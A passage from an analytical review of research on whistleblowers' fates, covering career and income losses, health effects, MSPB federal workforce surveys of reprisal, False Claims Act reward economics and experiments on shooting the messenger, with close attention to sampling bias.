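These ranges reflect only what the researchers could not find out about the 30 people, not the sampling error from choosing those 30 at random. By a standard calculation, 17 cases out of 30 is compatible with a true rate of about 39% to 73% among the people on the lists, a wider range than the missing information creates. Even that range does not apply to whistleblowers whom nobody put on a list.

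### What happened to careers and incomes

Only two of the 22 drug-company insiders still worked in the pharmaceutical industry after their case settled. Just five mentioned losing their jobs, so a count of dismissals would miss most of these departures. Five insiders told Kesselheim and colleagues that they had been shut out of other work. One said they lost a new job after their old company telephoned the new employer.

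The interviews also suggest how an honest employee's record can get worse. Eleven of the 26 whistleblowers had refused at the start to take part in the conduct that led to the suit. Insiders who refused said their results began to lag behind those of colleagues who had increased their sales through illegal marketing. A manager could then have pointed to a real fall in performance.

Leaving the industry is not always a career loss, though. Some of the 20 may have chosen to leave, especially after a large payout. Kesselheim and colleagues also had no comparison group of employees who stayed silent, some of whom would have moved to other industries over the same years.

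All 26 whistleblowers received a share of the money the government recovered. The amounts ranged from $100,000 to $42 million, with a median of $3 million after legal fees and taxes. Yet at least eight insiders described financial devastation. One had sold a rental house and then the family home, and had lost cars and retirement savings. The awards did not prevent this hardship because the suits took an average of 4.9 years from filing to closure, and as long as nine, during which the whistleblowers did not know whether they would receive anything.

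A majority thought their payout was small given the time they had spent and the damage to their careers. But 22 of the 26 felt that what they had done was important.

Kenny and Fotaki measured losses more directly in *Post-disclosure Survival Strategies*. Between March and June 2018 they surveyed 92 whistleblowers, most of them in the United States and Britain. They had also interviewed 58 whistleblowers over the preceding year. They found participants through advocacy groups and personal contacts, then through those contacts' recommendations. They accepted only people who had left their role because of the disclosure, whether by dismissal, resignation or an internal move.

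Fifty-eight of the 92 participants, or 63%, said their employer had dismissed them, 26 had resigned, and 57 had at some point been demoted or given more menial work. Nobody who had kept the same role could take part, so the 63% cannot be read as a dismissal rate for all whistleblowers. The study is more useful as evidence of what whistleblowers lose when they leave their jobs.

Sixty people gave their earnings from before the disclosure and at the time of the survey. Forty earned less than before, nine earned about the same and eleven earned more. The report also gives an average fall in earnings of 67%, which is hard to reconcile with those numbers. An average fall that large across all 60 people would require all 40 to have lost their entire income and the eleven to have gained almost nothing. The figure may describe total earnings or a smaller group, or it may be the share of people whose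 earnings fell, also 67%, mistakenly reported as the size of the fall.

Kenny and Fotaki put the average total cost of disclosing at £216,987, counting lost income and new expenses such as legal fees, health care and retraining. Among people who had lost earnings, the average was £483,654. A few very large losses pull these averages up. Thirty-nine of the 92 respondents reported costs above £100,000, so the median was at most £100,000, less than half the overall average. Of the 40 who estimated their legal costs, 23 had spent more than £10,000 and two had spent more than £1 million.

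Those who had been out of work were jobless for an average of three and a half years. Of the 77 people who answered a question about blacklisting, most said they had been blacklisted, and 63.6% said they had written proof, which nobody checked. The answers add up to 113%, so some people must have given more than one.

Among Beri and Baker's 30 famous cases, the disclosure harmed the person's career in 43–57%, made little or no difference in 23–40% and helped in 17–30%. Their example of someone who benefited is Erin Brockovich, who received $2.5 million after exposing the utility Pacific Gas and Electric and is now a clean water activist. She never worked for the company, so she had no career there to lose. But at least 27 of the 30 were insiders, so some insiders must have benefited too.

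### Time, health and family

Disclosing wrongdoing can take up as much time as a job. Of the 61 people who estimated their hours for Kenny and Fotaki, 24 had spent more than 1,000, or about six months of full-time work, and two had spent more than 10,000. One interviewee called whistleblowing "an unpaid job". The whistleblowers had to learn the law, collect evidence, and persuade lawyers, journalists and politicians to help. Many were fighting over both the original wrongdoing and their own treatment.

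Some of the strain on the drug-company whistleblowers came from cooperating with the authorities rather than from their employers. Fourteen of the 22 insiders took an active part in the investigation, for instance by wearing a hidden recorder to meetings or copying files for investigators. One met an FBI agent in a car at a motorway rest stop to be fitted with a recorder before a morning meeting. Ten of the 26 whistleblowers described conflict with the government's investigators, and others complained that nobody told them how the case was going.

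Thirteen of the 26 whistleblowers reported stress-related illness, including panic attacks, insomnia, shingles and migraines. Six, all insiders, described divorce, severe marital strain or other family conflict. None of the four outsiders reported similar problems, though they had been through the same kind of lawsuit. The difference suggests that litigation is harder on people who depend on the accused company for a living, but four outsiders are too few to prove it.

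In Kenny and Fotaki's survey, 66% said their mental health had worsened and 67% said their physical health had. Only one of the 58 interviewees could say with certainty that their health had not suffered, and some had attempted suicide. Interviewees also described marriages that broke down, children who had to change school or move house, and parents who became ill with worry. One interviewee was living with their parents at 53.

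In the survey, 24% of respondents said their mental health was better than before, and 71% said that disclosing had given them peace of mind. Those who reported a positive career change were more than five times as likely to report better mental health. Good work may have helped them recover, but people in better mental health are also more able to find good work.

All of these results rest on respondents' memories and their own judgement of what caused their problems. Neither study had medical records or measurements from before the disclosure. Every respondent attributed the change in their health to the disclosure. They are probably right about the general cause, since five years of conflict and lost income would make many people ill, but the size of the effect is much less certain.

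### Which way the samples lean

| Study | Who could enter the sample | Size | Likely effect on the figures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dyck and colleagues | Employees named in the press as the first to expose a large alleged fraud | 17 cases | Raises the rate of harm, since quiet cases are missing |
| Kesselheim and colleagues | People whose suits against drug companies ended in a settlement | 26 interviews | Makes payouts look normal, and leaves out problems that companies fixed |
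| Kenny and Fotaki | People who had already left their role because of a disclosure | 92 survey responses, 58 interviews | Cannot show how many people leave |
| Beri and Baker | People on public lists of notable whistleblowers | 30 cases | Exaggerates both ruin and success |

Three of the research teams suggested their figures might understate the harm. Dyck and colleagues reasoned that people who speak up expect to gain more than they lose, so those who stayed silent might have fared worse if they had spoken up. Kesselheim and colleagues pointed out that whistleblowers whose suits failed probably had a harder time than those who won. Kenny and Fotaki thought people who knew an advocacy group were better supported than most.

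These arguments are reasonable, but they all compare the sample with people who were likely to do worse, not with employees who raised a concern, saw the employer deal with it and carried on working. Eighteen of the 22 drug-company insiders had first tried to solve the problem inside the company. If any of them had succeeded, there would probably have been no lawsuit and no interview. Surveys of whole workforces can include people whose concerns were resolved, and these surveys generally find much less retaliation.

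Dyck and colleagues' method has the same gap. They left 64 of the 216 frauds out of most of their analysis because the company's own managers or directors had revealed them. They tried to credit an employee wherever the threat of exposure had forced the company to reveal the fraud, but an employee who quietly persuaded a director to act might never have been mentioned in the newspapers. They also accepted that unnamed employees could have tipped off some of the journalists and others credited with exposing frauds. Employees who stayed hidden were probably safer than the 17 whose names became known.

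Studying famous cases can exaggerate success as well as ruin, since journalists also write about whistleblowers who win millions or become campaigners. Someone who made an accurate report and then worked quietly until retirement is unlikely to appear on a public list. Beri and Baker acknowledged that their sample leaned towards famous and successful cases. In at least 83% of the cases in their sample, the last report went to someone outside the organisation, a far higher share than on the British advice line.

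Their cases also overlap with the best-known individual stories. Walter Tamosaitis, the Hanford engineer, is one of the 30, and the National Security Agency appears three times. Because of this overlap, the case histories and this dataset don't separately confirm each other.

### Whether being right made a difference

The studies vary in how well they establish that the whistleblowers were right. Kenny and Fotaki don't describe any check on whether the disclosures were accurate. Dyck and colleagues removed the weakest lawsuits but still called all 216 frauds "alleged", because the companies almost always settled without admitting wrongdoing. Beri and Baker say their sample includes only reports that had some effect on the wrongdoing, so most of them were probably accurate.

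Kesselheim and colleagues have the strongest evidence. The Justice Department had taken up every case in their study, and the companies had paid between $10 million and $1.4 billion to settle. A settlement is not a court finding, but companies don't often pay such sums over a baseless complaint. As a group, these whistleblowers nearly meet the conditions of accuracy and receipt, yet 18 of the 22 insiders reported pressure.

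Being right therefore gave the insiders little protection at the time, partly because official confirmation came so late. When they first objected, four were told that the conduct was legal, and twelve had their complaints dismissed and were told to follow orders. A settlement could vindicate and pay them years later, but that was too late to stop a manager from taking away a sales territory.

None of these studies compares accurate whistleblowers with mistaken ones, so they cannot show which group fares worse. An employer might punish an accurate report more harshly because it is more dangerous, or might find it easier to fire someone whose claim turned out to be wrong. The studies also cannot show what happens to people who are right but never vindicated. When the Justice Department declines to join a qui tam suit, the case is often dismissed and may remain sealed. An insider whose case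 ended this way could have given the government accurate evidence and lost a career over it, but would have received no payout and could not have been included in the study.

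## Surveys of whole workforces, and why their figures are lower

Researchers can survey a random sample of a whole workforce to reach people whose concerns never became a lawsuit or a news story. They ask employees whether they saw wrongdoing, whether they reported it, whether anyone identified them as the source, and what happened to them afterwards. The answers cover people who said nothing and people whose managers thanked them, two groups that samples of known whistleblowers miss.

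The US Merit Systems Protection Board, the tribunal for federal employees, must also by law study the civil service, and it has run surveys of this kind since 1980. In the four surveys that covered what happened to people after they reported wrongdoing, most of those identified as the source of a report described no reprisal or threat of reprisal.

### The questions

In December 1980 the Merit Systems Protection Board mailed questionnaires to the homes of about 13,000 employees in 15 federal departments and agencies. The Board listed ten activities, from stealing federal money to tolerating a danger to public health, and asked employees which they had seen, or had direct evidence of, in the past 12 months. *Blowing the Whistle in the Federal Government* (1984), the Board's report, compares the results with those of a second survey, in July 1983, which covered most of the executive branch.

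In 1983 the Board first asked people about "one or more illegal or wasteful activities involving your agency", and told them not to count rumours or newspaper stories. Those who had seen something picked the most serious example and said whether they had reported it. Talking to relatives or mentioning it informally to co-workers did not count as reporting it. The Board then asked those who had made a report, "Were you identified as the source of the report?" Only those who said yes answered the questions about consequences, including whether managers had punished them, or threatened to, in the past 12 months because of something they had reported.

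The Board asked much the same questions in 1992 and 2010.

| Survey | Replies (response rate) | Saw wrongdoing | Of those, reported it | Of those, identified | Of those, perceived reprisal or a threat |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1980 | 8,592 (66%) | 45% | 30% | 76% | 20% |
| 1983 | 4,897 (65%) | 23% | 30% | 61% | 24% |
| 1992 | 13,432 (64%) | 18% | 50% | 56% | 37% |
| 2010 | About 42,000 (58%) | 11% | 65%, including people who told only friends, family or co-workers | 43% | 36% |

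The new wording may partly explain the steep fall in the share who saw wrongdoing between 1980 and 1983, though the Board doubted it could explain all of it. The 65% for 2010 uses a broad definition, so it isn't comparable with the earlier figures either. The Merit Systems Protection Board's *Blowing the Whistle* (2011) gives a 1992 figure of 60% under the same definition.

### What happened to the people identified

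In 1980, 55% of identified reporters said nothing had happened to them, and about 11% said management had given them credit. In 2010, 44% said nothing had happened and 7% said they had received credit. Many of the others said only that a supervisor or co-worker was unhappy with them.

The figure of about a third who perceived reprisal in 1992 and 2010 includes people whom managers threatened but did not punish. On the Board's 2010 list of possible effects, 22% of identified reporters ticked an actual reprisal and 13% ticked a threat.

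The choice of denominator matters even more. In 2010, about 400 people, or 36% of identified reporters, perceived a reprisal or threat. If nobody who went unidentified did, as the Board assumed in its earlier reports, those 400 were about 15% of everyone who told somebody, 10% of everyone who saw wrongdoing, and 1% of everyone who answered the survey.

The rate of reported reprisal among identified reporters rose from 24% in 1983 to 37% in 1992, even though Congress had strengthened the law in 1989. Part of the rise may reflect a change in what people counted as reprisal. In 1992 the Board added shunning and verbal harassment to its printed list of reprisals, and both were among the most common answers.

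The next table shows what happened to people who said they had experienced a reprisal or threat. They could choose more than one form.

| Form of reprisal experienced | 1992 | 2010 |
|---|---|---|
| Shunning by co-workers or managers | 49% | 64% |
| Verbal harassment or intimidation | 48% | 54% |
| Poor performance appraisal | 48% | 50% |
| Denial of an award | 31% | 47% |
| Less desirable or less important duties | 36% | 46% |
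| Denial of training | 19% | 40% |
| Denial of promotion | 19% | 39% |
| Transfer to a job with less desirable duties | 23% | 29% |
| Demotion | 3% | 15% |
| Suspension | 3% | 15% |
| Move to another location | 5% | 14% |
| Dismissal | 1% | 9% |

Most of the common forms of retaliation leave the person in the same job, and very few of these people had suffered career loss. The 2010 figures have a margin of error of about five percentage points, so some of the increases are real changes in what people perceived and others may be noise. The 1983 figures are even less reliable because they are based on as few as 55 people.

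Few of those who perceived a reprisal took it to a tribunal. In 1992, 43% did nothing about it, according to the Merit Systems Protection Board's *Whistleblowing in the Federal Government* (1993). Of those who did act, 45% said acting got them into more trouble, 44% said it made no difference, and 9% said the employer withdrew the reprisal. By 2010 the share who did nothing had fallen to 26%, but only 4% had filed an action with the Board, so its case statistics may cover about the same small share of the federal employees who believe they have suffered reprisal.

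### Whom they told

People who saw wrongdoing in 2010 mostly kept it within the agency. A third told their immediate supervisor, 20% a higher supervisor, 9% a more senior official and 5% the agency's inspector general. Only 1.8% told a member of Congress or congressional staff, and 0.6% told the news media. The survey had more than 40,000 respondents, but only roughly 80 of them had seen wrongdoing and taken it to Congress, and few of those can have testified in public. The Merit Systems Protection Board tabulated whom people told separately from the reprisals they faced, so its tables do not show whether those 80 fared worse than people who told a supervisor.

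### The later surveys

In 2016 the Merit Systems Protection Board asked a new sample a different question, and 14,473 people replied, a response rate of 39%. The question was whether, in the past two years, an official in the respondent's work unit had taken or threatened a personnel action against an employee for disclosing wrongdoing. Of those who felt able to judge, 14.3% said they had seen or experienced this, up from 8.1% in 2010 (*The Perceived Incidence of Prohibited Personnel Practices*, 2019). By 2021 the figure had dropped to 6.5% (*Perceptions of Prohibited Personnel Practices*, 2023).

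These percentages are lower than "about a third", but they measure the share of the whole workforce that has noticed retaliation, not the share of people who report wrongdoing and suffer for it. In the 2010 survey, about 1% of respondents said they had suffered a reprisal or threat in the past year, while 8.1% had seen or suffered one in the past two years. Much of that difference is probably because several colleagues can see the same person being punished.

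The swings between surveys are hard to interpret. Complaints to the Office of Special Counsel about all prohibited practices also rose between 2010 and 2016, from 2,415 to 4,124 a year, which suggests that something had changed. But agencies had been teaching staff to recognise such practices. A Board newsletter quoted in Government Executive's *Feds Reported ‘Notable Levels’ of Perceived Banned Personnel Practices in 2021* (2023) warned of the survey data that "we cannot use it to state what actually happened".

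### Why people kept quiet

In all three surveys that asked people why they had not reported what they saw, the most common reason was a belief that nothing would be done. In 1980, 53% of those who stayed silent gave this reason, and 20% said reporting was too risky. In 1983 the figures were 61% and 34%. In 1992, 59% thought nothing would be done, 33% feared retaliation at work, 28% thought reporting too risky and 20% feared that someone would disclose their identity. People could give several reasons. Only 6% thought the matter was not serious enough.

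The 1992 respondents doubted the people who would receive their report, not whether the problem could be solved. Only 10% of those who stayed silent said that nothing *could* be done.

In 2010 the Board asked all respondents what would affect a future decision to report. The most common concerns were whether they had enough proof (74%), whether the problem was serious enough (58%) and the belief that nothing would be done (54%). Fewer mentioned suspension, demotion or dismissal (37%).

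These answers may understate fear, since calling a report pointless is easier than admitting to being afraid. The 1983 data offer some support for this. 42% of employees with at least 30 years' service, many of whom could retire, had reported what they saw, while no group with shorter service exceeded 31%. The Merit Systems Protection Board thought these employees had less to fear because they depended less on the job. Managers may also have been more likely to listen to them because of their seniority.

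The two reasons also work together, because people will accept a risk if they expect their report to make a difference. In 1992, 78% of those who saw a danger to public health or safety reported it, compared with 35% of those who saw someone use an official position for personal benefit.

### What the surveys miss

The Merit Systems Protection Board sent questionnaires only to current federal employees, so its surveys missed anyone who was dismissed and never returned to federal work. They are therefore weakest on dismissal, the outcome that matters most here. The 9% who reported a dismissal in 2010 puzzled the Board, because they must have got their jobs back or found new federal ones.

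The 12-month limit also leaves out slow reprisals. In the 1983 survey, people who had seen no wrongdoing in the past year skipped every later question, even if managers were still punishing them for an older report. A removal as slow as Ernest Fitzgerald's could fall outside the limit.

Several people in the case histories could not have been in the samples. In 1983 the Board left out the FBI, the CIA and the National Security Agency, where Thomas Drake worked. It also did not survey employees of contractors, such as the Thiokol engineers. Federal employees have more legal protection against dismissal than most workers at private companies, so rates at companies may be higher than these.

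Other weaknesses could make the rates too high. A person who files a report and then gets a poor appraisal may wrongly connect the two, and managers often don't explain their decisions. In 2016, employees who said they had experienced any prohibited practice were much less engaged in their work than others. The Merit Systems Protection Board could not tell whether mistreatment had made them disengaged or whether disengaged people were quicker to see mistreatment.

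Nobody checked whether the reports were true. In 2010, 39% of those who had seen wrongdoing chose waste caused by a badly managed programme, making it the most common type. Whether a programme is wasteful is largely a matter of opinion. In 1992, 70% of the people who chose this type had seen it outside their own work group, where they were more likely to misunderstand it. Some respondents that year gave efforts to promote women and minorities as their example of waste. So the surveys include mistaken reports as well as accurate ones, and they count serious disclosures together with everyday complaints that a manager would have little reason to punish.

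### A count of 1,000 employees

The low rates in these surveys and the high rates in samples of known whistleblowers, such as the 82% from newspaper cases, can both be right if a small number of people face most of the risk. To show how, the following count applies percentages from the 1992 survey to 1,000 employees who see wrongdoing. That survey was the last to report separately on people who told someone other than friends, family and co-workers.

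| Step | People | Source |
|---|---|---|
| See wrongdoing | 1,000 | Starting number |
| Stay silent, or tell only friends, family or co-workers | 500 | 1992 survey |
| Report to someone else | 500 | 1992 survey |
| Report and remain unidentified | 220 | 1992 survey |
| Report and are identified | 280 | 1992 survey |
| Are identified and perceive reprisal or a threat | 104 | 1992 survey |

The next step is to divide the 280 identified reporters by how far they took the matter. The survey does not give this breakdown, so most of the numbers are assumptions.

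| How far they went | People | Perceive reprisal or a threat | Lose their careers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stay inside the agency | 260 (assumed) | 88 (what remains of the 104) | 5 (assumed) |
| Go outside, but not in public | 16 (assumed) | 12 (assumed) | 4 (assumed) |
| Testify in public under their own names | 4 (assumed) | 4 (assumed) | 3 (assumed) |
| Total | 280 (survey) | 104 (survey) | 12 (sum of assumed numbers) |

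Four public witnesses is probably too many, given that only 19 in every 1,000 observers in 1992 told anyone in Congress.

On these numbers, all four public witnesses suffer reprisal or threats, and three of them (75%) lose their careers. Among all 280 identified reporters, 37% suffer reprisal and only 4% lose their careers. Of the 1,000 people who saw wrongdoing, 1.2% lose their careers. A journalist who knew only the four witnesses would conclude that telling the truth ruins people, while a personnel director who knew all 280 reporters would conclude that it is usually safe.

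More people lost their careers after reporting only through the agency's own channels (five) than after speaking as public witnesses (three). The risk to each internal reporter is small, about 2%, but internal reporters far outnumber public witnesses and are the least likely to appear in a newspaper.

Missing the people who lost their careers would have changed the survey's overall rate very little. Suppose that all 12 of them were among the 104 and had left before the questionnaires went out. The Board would then have counted 92 reprisals or threats among 268 people, a rate of 34% instead of 37%, and would have found no lost careers.

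None of this proves that public witnesses run a higher risk, because the survey totals are also consistent with equal risk. If the 12 losses fell at random among the 280, most likely none of the four witnesses would lose a career, but selection bias could still make the cases in the newspapers look just as bad.

### Data that could decide between them

The Board could begin by using its existing survey answers to compare reprisals against people who told Congress with reprisals against people who told only a supervisor. About 45 respondents in 1992 and 80 in 2010 had told someone in Congress. With so few people, the comparison could reveal a very large difference but not a moderate one, and it would still leave out anyone dismissed for good.

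A better test would start from a complete list of witnesses instead of a survey. Researchers could take everyone who testified against their own employer to a set of committees over several years, and track their jobs and pay for at least five years afterwards, including those who left. They would need to check which reports were accurate, and compare each witness with colleagues of similar rank and past performance ratings who had reported an equally serious problem internally. If public testimony is what makes disclosure dangerous, witnesses who were right should lose their careers far more often than colleagues who were right but only reported internally.

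The committee that heard the stationmaster John Hood in 1891 left something close to such a list. About one in thirty of its witnesses were proven to have suffered reprisals. That rate is a minimum, but it is far below the 75% assumed in the count.

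## Income and court records

*Cash-for-information whistleblower programs* (Dey, Heese and Pérez-Cavazos, 2021) comes closest to tracking a complete list of disclosers. The researchers studied people who sued under the False Claims Act, and began with a Justice Department list of 5,138 suits that whistleblowers filed between 1994 and 2012. The list included whistleblowers whether or not they had appeared in a newspaper or joined an advocacy group. The researchers concluded that the financial and social consequences "do not appear to be particularly severe". Their study is the most serious challenge to the view that whistleblowing ruins people.

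Their evidence suggests that most of the whistleblowers they could trace found work again. But they measure income indirectly, and their conclusion depends partly on a reward that someone who only informs a legislature will not get.

### What the whistleblowers alleged

A whistleblower files a qui tam suit under seal, so at first only the court and the government know about it. The Justice Department investigates, typically for about two years, and then decides whether to join. A successful whistleblower receives 15–25% of the recovery if the department joins and 25–30% if it does not.

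Dey and colleagues obtained court documents for 1,926 of the suits and identified 1,635 employees among those who filed them. Most were ordinary staff, about a quarter were middle managers, and 4% were senior executives.

In 897 cases the employee had complained inside the company first. By the employees' own account, the company ignored 61% of these complaints and investigated 6%. In the study's best-known figures, companies fired the whistleblower in 37% of cases and did not retaliate in 21%. But those are percentages of 1,355 answers, and one person could report several forms of retaliation. Both figures are higher when counted by person. Of the 897 employees, 505 (56%) said the company had fired them, and 275 (31%) reported no retaliation.

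These are allegations by people who were suing the company, and they had a reason to describe its conduct as badly as they could.

### Later jobs

The researchers found online career profiles for 89 of the whistleblowers, all from publicly traded companies. On average, they spent 1.1 years between jobs. The next job was at least as good as the old one for 52% (better for 31% and equivalent for 21%). Another 10% took a worse job, and 21% became self-employed. The other profiles had too little information to tell. In their latest job, started an average of eight years after the suit, 58% had an equal or better position than before.

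Thirty-five percent changed industry for their next job, whereas nearly all of the drug-company insiders had left theirs. Dey and colleagues did not report how often the whistleblowers' coworkers changed industry, so some of these moves may have been ordinary career changes. Self-employment is also hard to interpret, because a consultant may have wanted independence or may have found nobody willing to hire them. Only six of the 89 were senior executives, and none of those six got an equal or better job next.

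### Comparing neighbourhoods

Dey and colleagues used the median income of each whistleblower's neighbourhood as a proxy for pay, because they did not have pay records. They searched public records for each person's address history, debts, bankruptcies, divorces and offences.

The researchers matched 86 of the 89 people with profiles to a colleague of similar age, and preferably the same sex, who had worked at the same company at the same time in a similar position. They then compared how the two people's neighbourhood incomes changed after the suit. Suppose a whistleblower and a colleague both live in neighbourhoods with a median income of $75,000. Some years later, the whistleblower's neighbourhood income has risen by $2,000 to $77,000, and the colleague's by $8,500 to $83,500. The researchers would count the $6,500 difference as the whistleblower's loss.

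Measured this way, whistleblowers' income was 7.3% lower in the year after filing, 8.1% lower over five years and 8.6% lower over ten. Their average neighbourhood income before the suit was about $75,600, and 8.6% of that is roughly $6,500 a year.

This income result comes from only 86 pairs, although the paper's summary mentions "up to 1,168 whistleblowers". Across the larger group, average neighbourhood income was almost the same in the year after filing as in the year before. That comparison has no control group, so it cannot show how much these people's incomes would have risen if they had stayed silent.

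In the first year, whistleblowers were also 7.7 percentage points more likely than their colleagues to face a lien (a creditor's claim on property) or a court judgment for money. The gap was about two points a year over the longer periods. Dey and colleagues found no clear rise in bankruptcy or divorce. The divorce result is weak because the records seem to miss most divorces. They list a divorce for only 2.1% of the 1,168 whistleblowers in the ten years before the suit and 0.5% in the ten years after, far below normal American rates.

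In *How Costly is Whistleblowing?*, a short summary of the research, Dey, Heese and Perez Cavazos wrote that middle managers did not appear to bear substantial costs. The full paper contradicts this, reporting that income over ten years was 7.8% lower for middle managers and 9.5% lower for ordinary employees.

### Weighing the reward against the loss

Dey and colleagues estimated a whistleblower's expected reward, the average over all suits including those that fail, at about $140,000, nearly three years' pay for the median employee of a public company. They multiplied the proportion of suits that settled (18.5%) by the average settlement ($3.8 million) and the whistleblower's usual share of the settlement (20%).

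The table below subtracts an income loss of $6,500 a year from three possible rewards. The middle reward is the median whistleblower's share in cases where the government recovered money between fiscal 1987 and 2005, from GAO's *Information on False Claims Act Litigation* (2006).

| Reward | Net result after 10 years | Net result after 20 years |
|---|---|---|
| $140,000 (expected reward) | +$75,000 | +$10,000 |
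| $123,885 (median in successful cases) | +$58,885 | −$6,115 |
| None | −$65,000 | −$130,000 |

The expected reward would cover about 21.5 years of losses. The 20-year results assume the loss continues unchanged, although Dey and colleagues followed people for only ten years after filing. The table also leaves out tax, inflation and interest.

It also leaves out time between jobs, which a person's address would hardly reflect. At the study's median salary of about $50,600, 1.1 years without pay costs about $56,000. Including that loss turns the 20-year gain of $10,000 into a loss of about $46,000. A whistleblower who received no reward would be about $186,000 worse off.

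A legislative witness is usually in the bottom row. Congress does not pay for testimony, and a qui tam suit requires a false claim on government money, so a warning about danger or mismanagement often cannot support one. A whistleblower who speaks in public can also lose the reward. A court can dismiss a suit if the whistleblower discusses it while it is under seal, and the law restricts suits based on allegations that are already public.

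### Why the average reward misleads

The $140,000 estimate is probably too low as an average. The $3.8 million settlement figure averages all district courts and years, including the many years in which a court had no settlements, so multiplying it by the 18.5% success rate counts the failures twice. The same paper reports that 27.3% of employees' claims settled, for an average of $15.6 million, which implies an expected reward of about $850,000. That is somewhat too high per person, because people who sue together share an award. The Department of Justice's *Fraud Statistics* also suggest a higher average, since whistleblowers filed 16,945 suits from fiscal 1987 to 2024 and received $9.51 billion, or about $561,000 per suit.

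Most of the employees' claims ended without a settlement, so the median reward across all claims was zero. The typical whistleblower therefore may not do better, even if the average is higher.

A few very large awards account for much of the difference. According to the law firm Zuckerman Law, one man received $266.4 million in 2022 from a settlement with the drug company Biogen, more than half of the $497.8 million awarded to all qui tam whistleblowers in fiscal 2022. Dividing the year's awards by the 659 suits filed that year gives about $755,000 per suit, or about $352,000 without his award and suit.

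The amount the government recovers is also a poor guide to what whistleblowers receive. In fiscal 2025, the government recovered a record sum of more than $6.8 billion under the False Claims Act. Whistleblowers received only $330 million, just over 6% of what their suits brought in, according to Morgan Lewis' *DOJ Announces Highest Ever Annual False Claims Act Recoveries* (2026). The law firm suggested that appeals and disputes over shares may have delayed some payments, and that a few large cases may have skewed the percentage.

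Most whistleblowers receive no reward, and those who do wait an average of four years after filing. TAF's *Who Blows the Whistle?*, an article from a whistleblower advocacy group, describes $140,000 as "the average reward", which might reasonably lead an employee to expect about that much.

### What the income figures can miss

Neighbourhood income reflects changes in a person's pay slowly and imprecisely. An engineer who loses a $120,000 salary but stays in the family home, living on savings or a partner's wages, shows almost no loss on this measure. The average also doesn't show how the losses are spread. A drop of 8.6% could mean that everyone moved somewhere slightly poorer, or that one person in four moved somewhere about a third poorer while the rest lost nothing. In the second case, a substantial minority could have had their careers ruined.

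Another problem is that Dey and colleagues compared the years before and after the suit, but some people had lost their jobs well before they sued. James Hicks warned a manager at the software company PeopleSoft that it was hiding discounts from the government. By his account, the company dismissed him in January 2000. His suit reached the court in March 2003, and the case settled for $98.5 million in 2006. For someone like Hicks, the year before the suit already falls after the dismissal, so the comparison would miss much of the loss.

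People whose careers never recovered are also less likely to keep an online profile. The job results and the matched income results both depend on the 89 people with profiles, about 5% of the employees in the study.

About 2,500 suits from the period remained under seal, so Dey and colleagues could not study them. Many were still under investigation. In others, the whistleblower still worked for the company and had persuaded the judge to keep the case secret. Leaving out these employees makes whistleblowing look more dangerous than it was.

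The study also covers a particular kind of disclosure. More than half of the suits concerned the federal health department, and the whistleblowers made their claims during a period of secrecy that a witness at a televised hearing does not have. Because most suits did not settle, the sample mixes people who were right with people who were wrong or could not prove their case, so it cannot show what happened to accurate whistleblowers.

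Payroll or tax records would give a much better measure of income, but researchers do not appear to have linked them to whistleblowers. The nearest substitute is the earnings people reported to Kenny and Fotaki, whose sample left out anyone who had kept the same role. Only three of the 58 people they interviewed had no trouble with the costs of speaking up, and two of those were comfortably off and at retirement age.

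### Whether rewards attract weak claims

Critics of rewards argue that money attracts baseless claims and encourages employees to bypass their managers. In *Whistleblowing*, a review of law and economics research, Bigus and Momsen (2023) noted that rewards strengthen the incentive to expose misconduct but may have unwanted side effects.

Dey and colleagues tested the critics' argument using three appeals court decisions that made suits more lucrative in some parts of the United States. A 1994 ruling limited the Justice Department's power to block settlements in suits it had not joined. A 2002 ruling allowed damages to exceed the amount in the original complaint, and a later one allowed penalties far larger than the damages. Each decision applied only to courts in its region, so the researchers could compare those courts with others before and after the change.

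Whistleblowers filed 6.9% more suits in the affected courts. The average court received fewer than three suits a year, so the increase is roughly one extra suit per court every four or five years. The estimate is uncertain. It is statistically significant only at the 10% level, and estimates from other versions of the analysis range from 5% to about 11%.

The additional suits showed no sign of being weaker. The share of suits that settled rose by 3 percentage points and the share the Justice Department joined rose by 3.2 points, compared with averages of about 18% each. The department also spent over a third longer investigating. Employees were no less likely to have raised the matter inside the company first.

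These results are evidence against the critics' view, but settlements are an imperfect test of merit. A company facing larger penalties has more reason to settle even a weak case, and the 1994 ruling made some settlements easier to reach. Dey and colleagues acknowledged that the department might have joined more suits in that region to stop whistleblowers and companies from making deals at the government's expense.

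Employees who went straight to the authorities did not seem to have weaker cases than those who complained internally first. About 31% of their claims settled, compared with 25% for the other group. Most gave no reason for bypassing the company. Of the 72 who said they feared retaliation, 44% obtained a settlement.

### Wages after stronger protection

Protecting whistleblowers may also affect the pay of people who never disclose anything. *Protected but Punished?* (Cho, Rhee and Kretschmer, 2025) found that companies with a history of misconduct may cut wages when the law gives whistleblowers more protection. It attributes the cuts largely to secrecy terms such as non-disclosure agreements. One possible explanation is that these companies had been paying employees partly for their silence, and paid less for it once the law made it harder to enforce.

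If wages fall across a whole company, comparing whistleblowers with their colleagues will not reveal it, because both groups lose the same amount.

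## Experiments on why people punish the bearer of bad news

Surveys and income records can show how whistleblowers fared, but not why anyone punished them. A real whistleblower may be abrasive, mistaken about details or bad at the job, and any of these could explain a poor appraisal. In an experiment, psychologists can make the news true and the messenger blameless, then test whether people still turn against the messenger.

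### Messengers who did nothing wrong

*Shooting the Messenger* (John, Blunden and Liu, 2019) reported eleven experiments on how people react to the bearer of bad news. In the first, each participant had a chance to win $2. One research assistant drew a number from a hat and handed it to another, who read it out. Participants who lost rated the second assistant as less likeable than winners did, though that assistant had no influence over the draw.

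The dislike was specific to the person who delivered the news. *“Shooting the messenger” is a psychological reality* (Warren, 2019) describes an experiment in which participants imagined a hospital appointment with two nurses. One gave the result of a skin biopsy, and the other was there to book a follow-up. Bad news lowered participants' ratings of the first nurse but not the second.

Participants disliked the messenger more when the news was harder to make sense of. In one scenario, an airport employee announced a three-hour delay. Participants liked the employee less if another plane had taken their flight's departure slot than if flights were still leaving in the scheduled order. John and colleagues suggest that people look for a reason behind bad luck and settle on whoever is closest to it. In another experiment, participants could win 50 cents by guessing whether the main headline in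 the next day's Wall Street Journal would have an odd or even number of words. Those who guessed wrong thought that the researcher who told them the result had hoped they would guess wrong.

Participants disliked the messenger less when they knew the messenger had good motives. *The Bearer of Bad News*, a psychologist's post on the blog Everyday Psych, reports that they were less negative about an assistant who would also have won money if they had won. An apology or an expression of sympathy did not reduce the dislike. If this carries over to real disclosures, rewards may make colleagues more hostile, because a whistleblower who is due a share of a fraud settlement gains from the company's loss.

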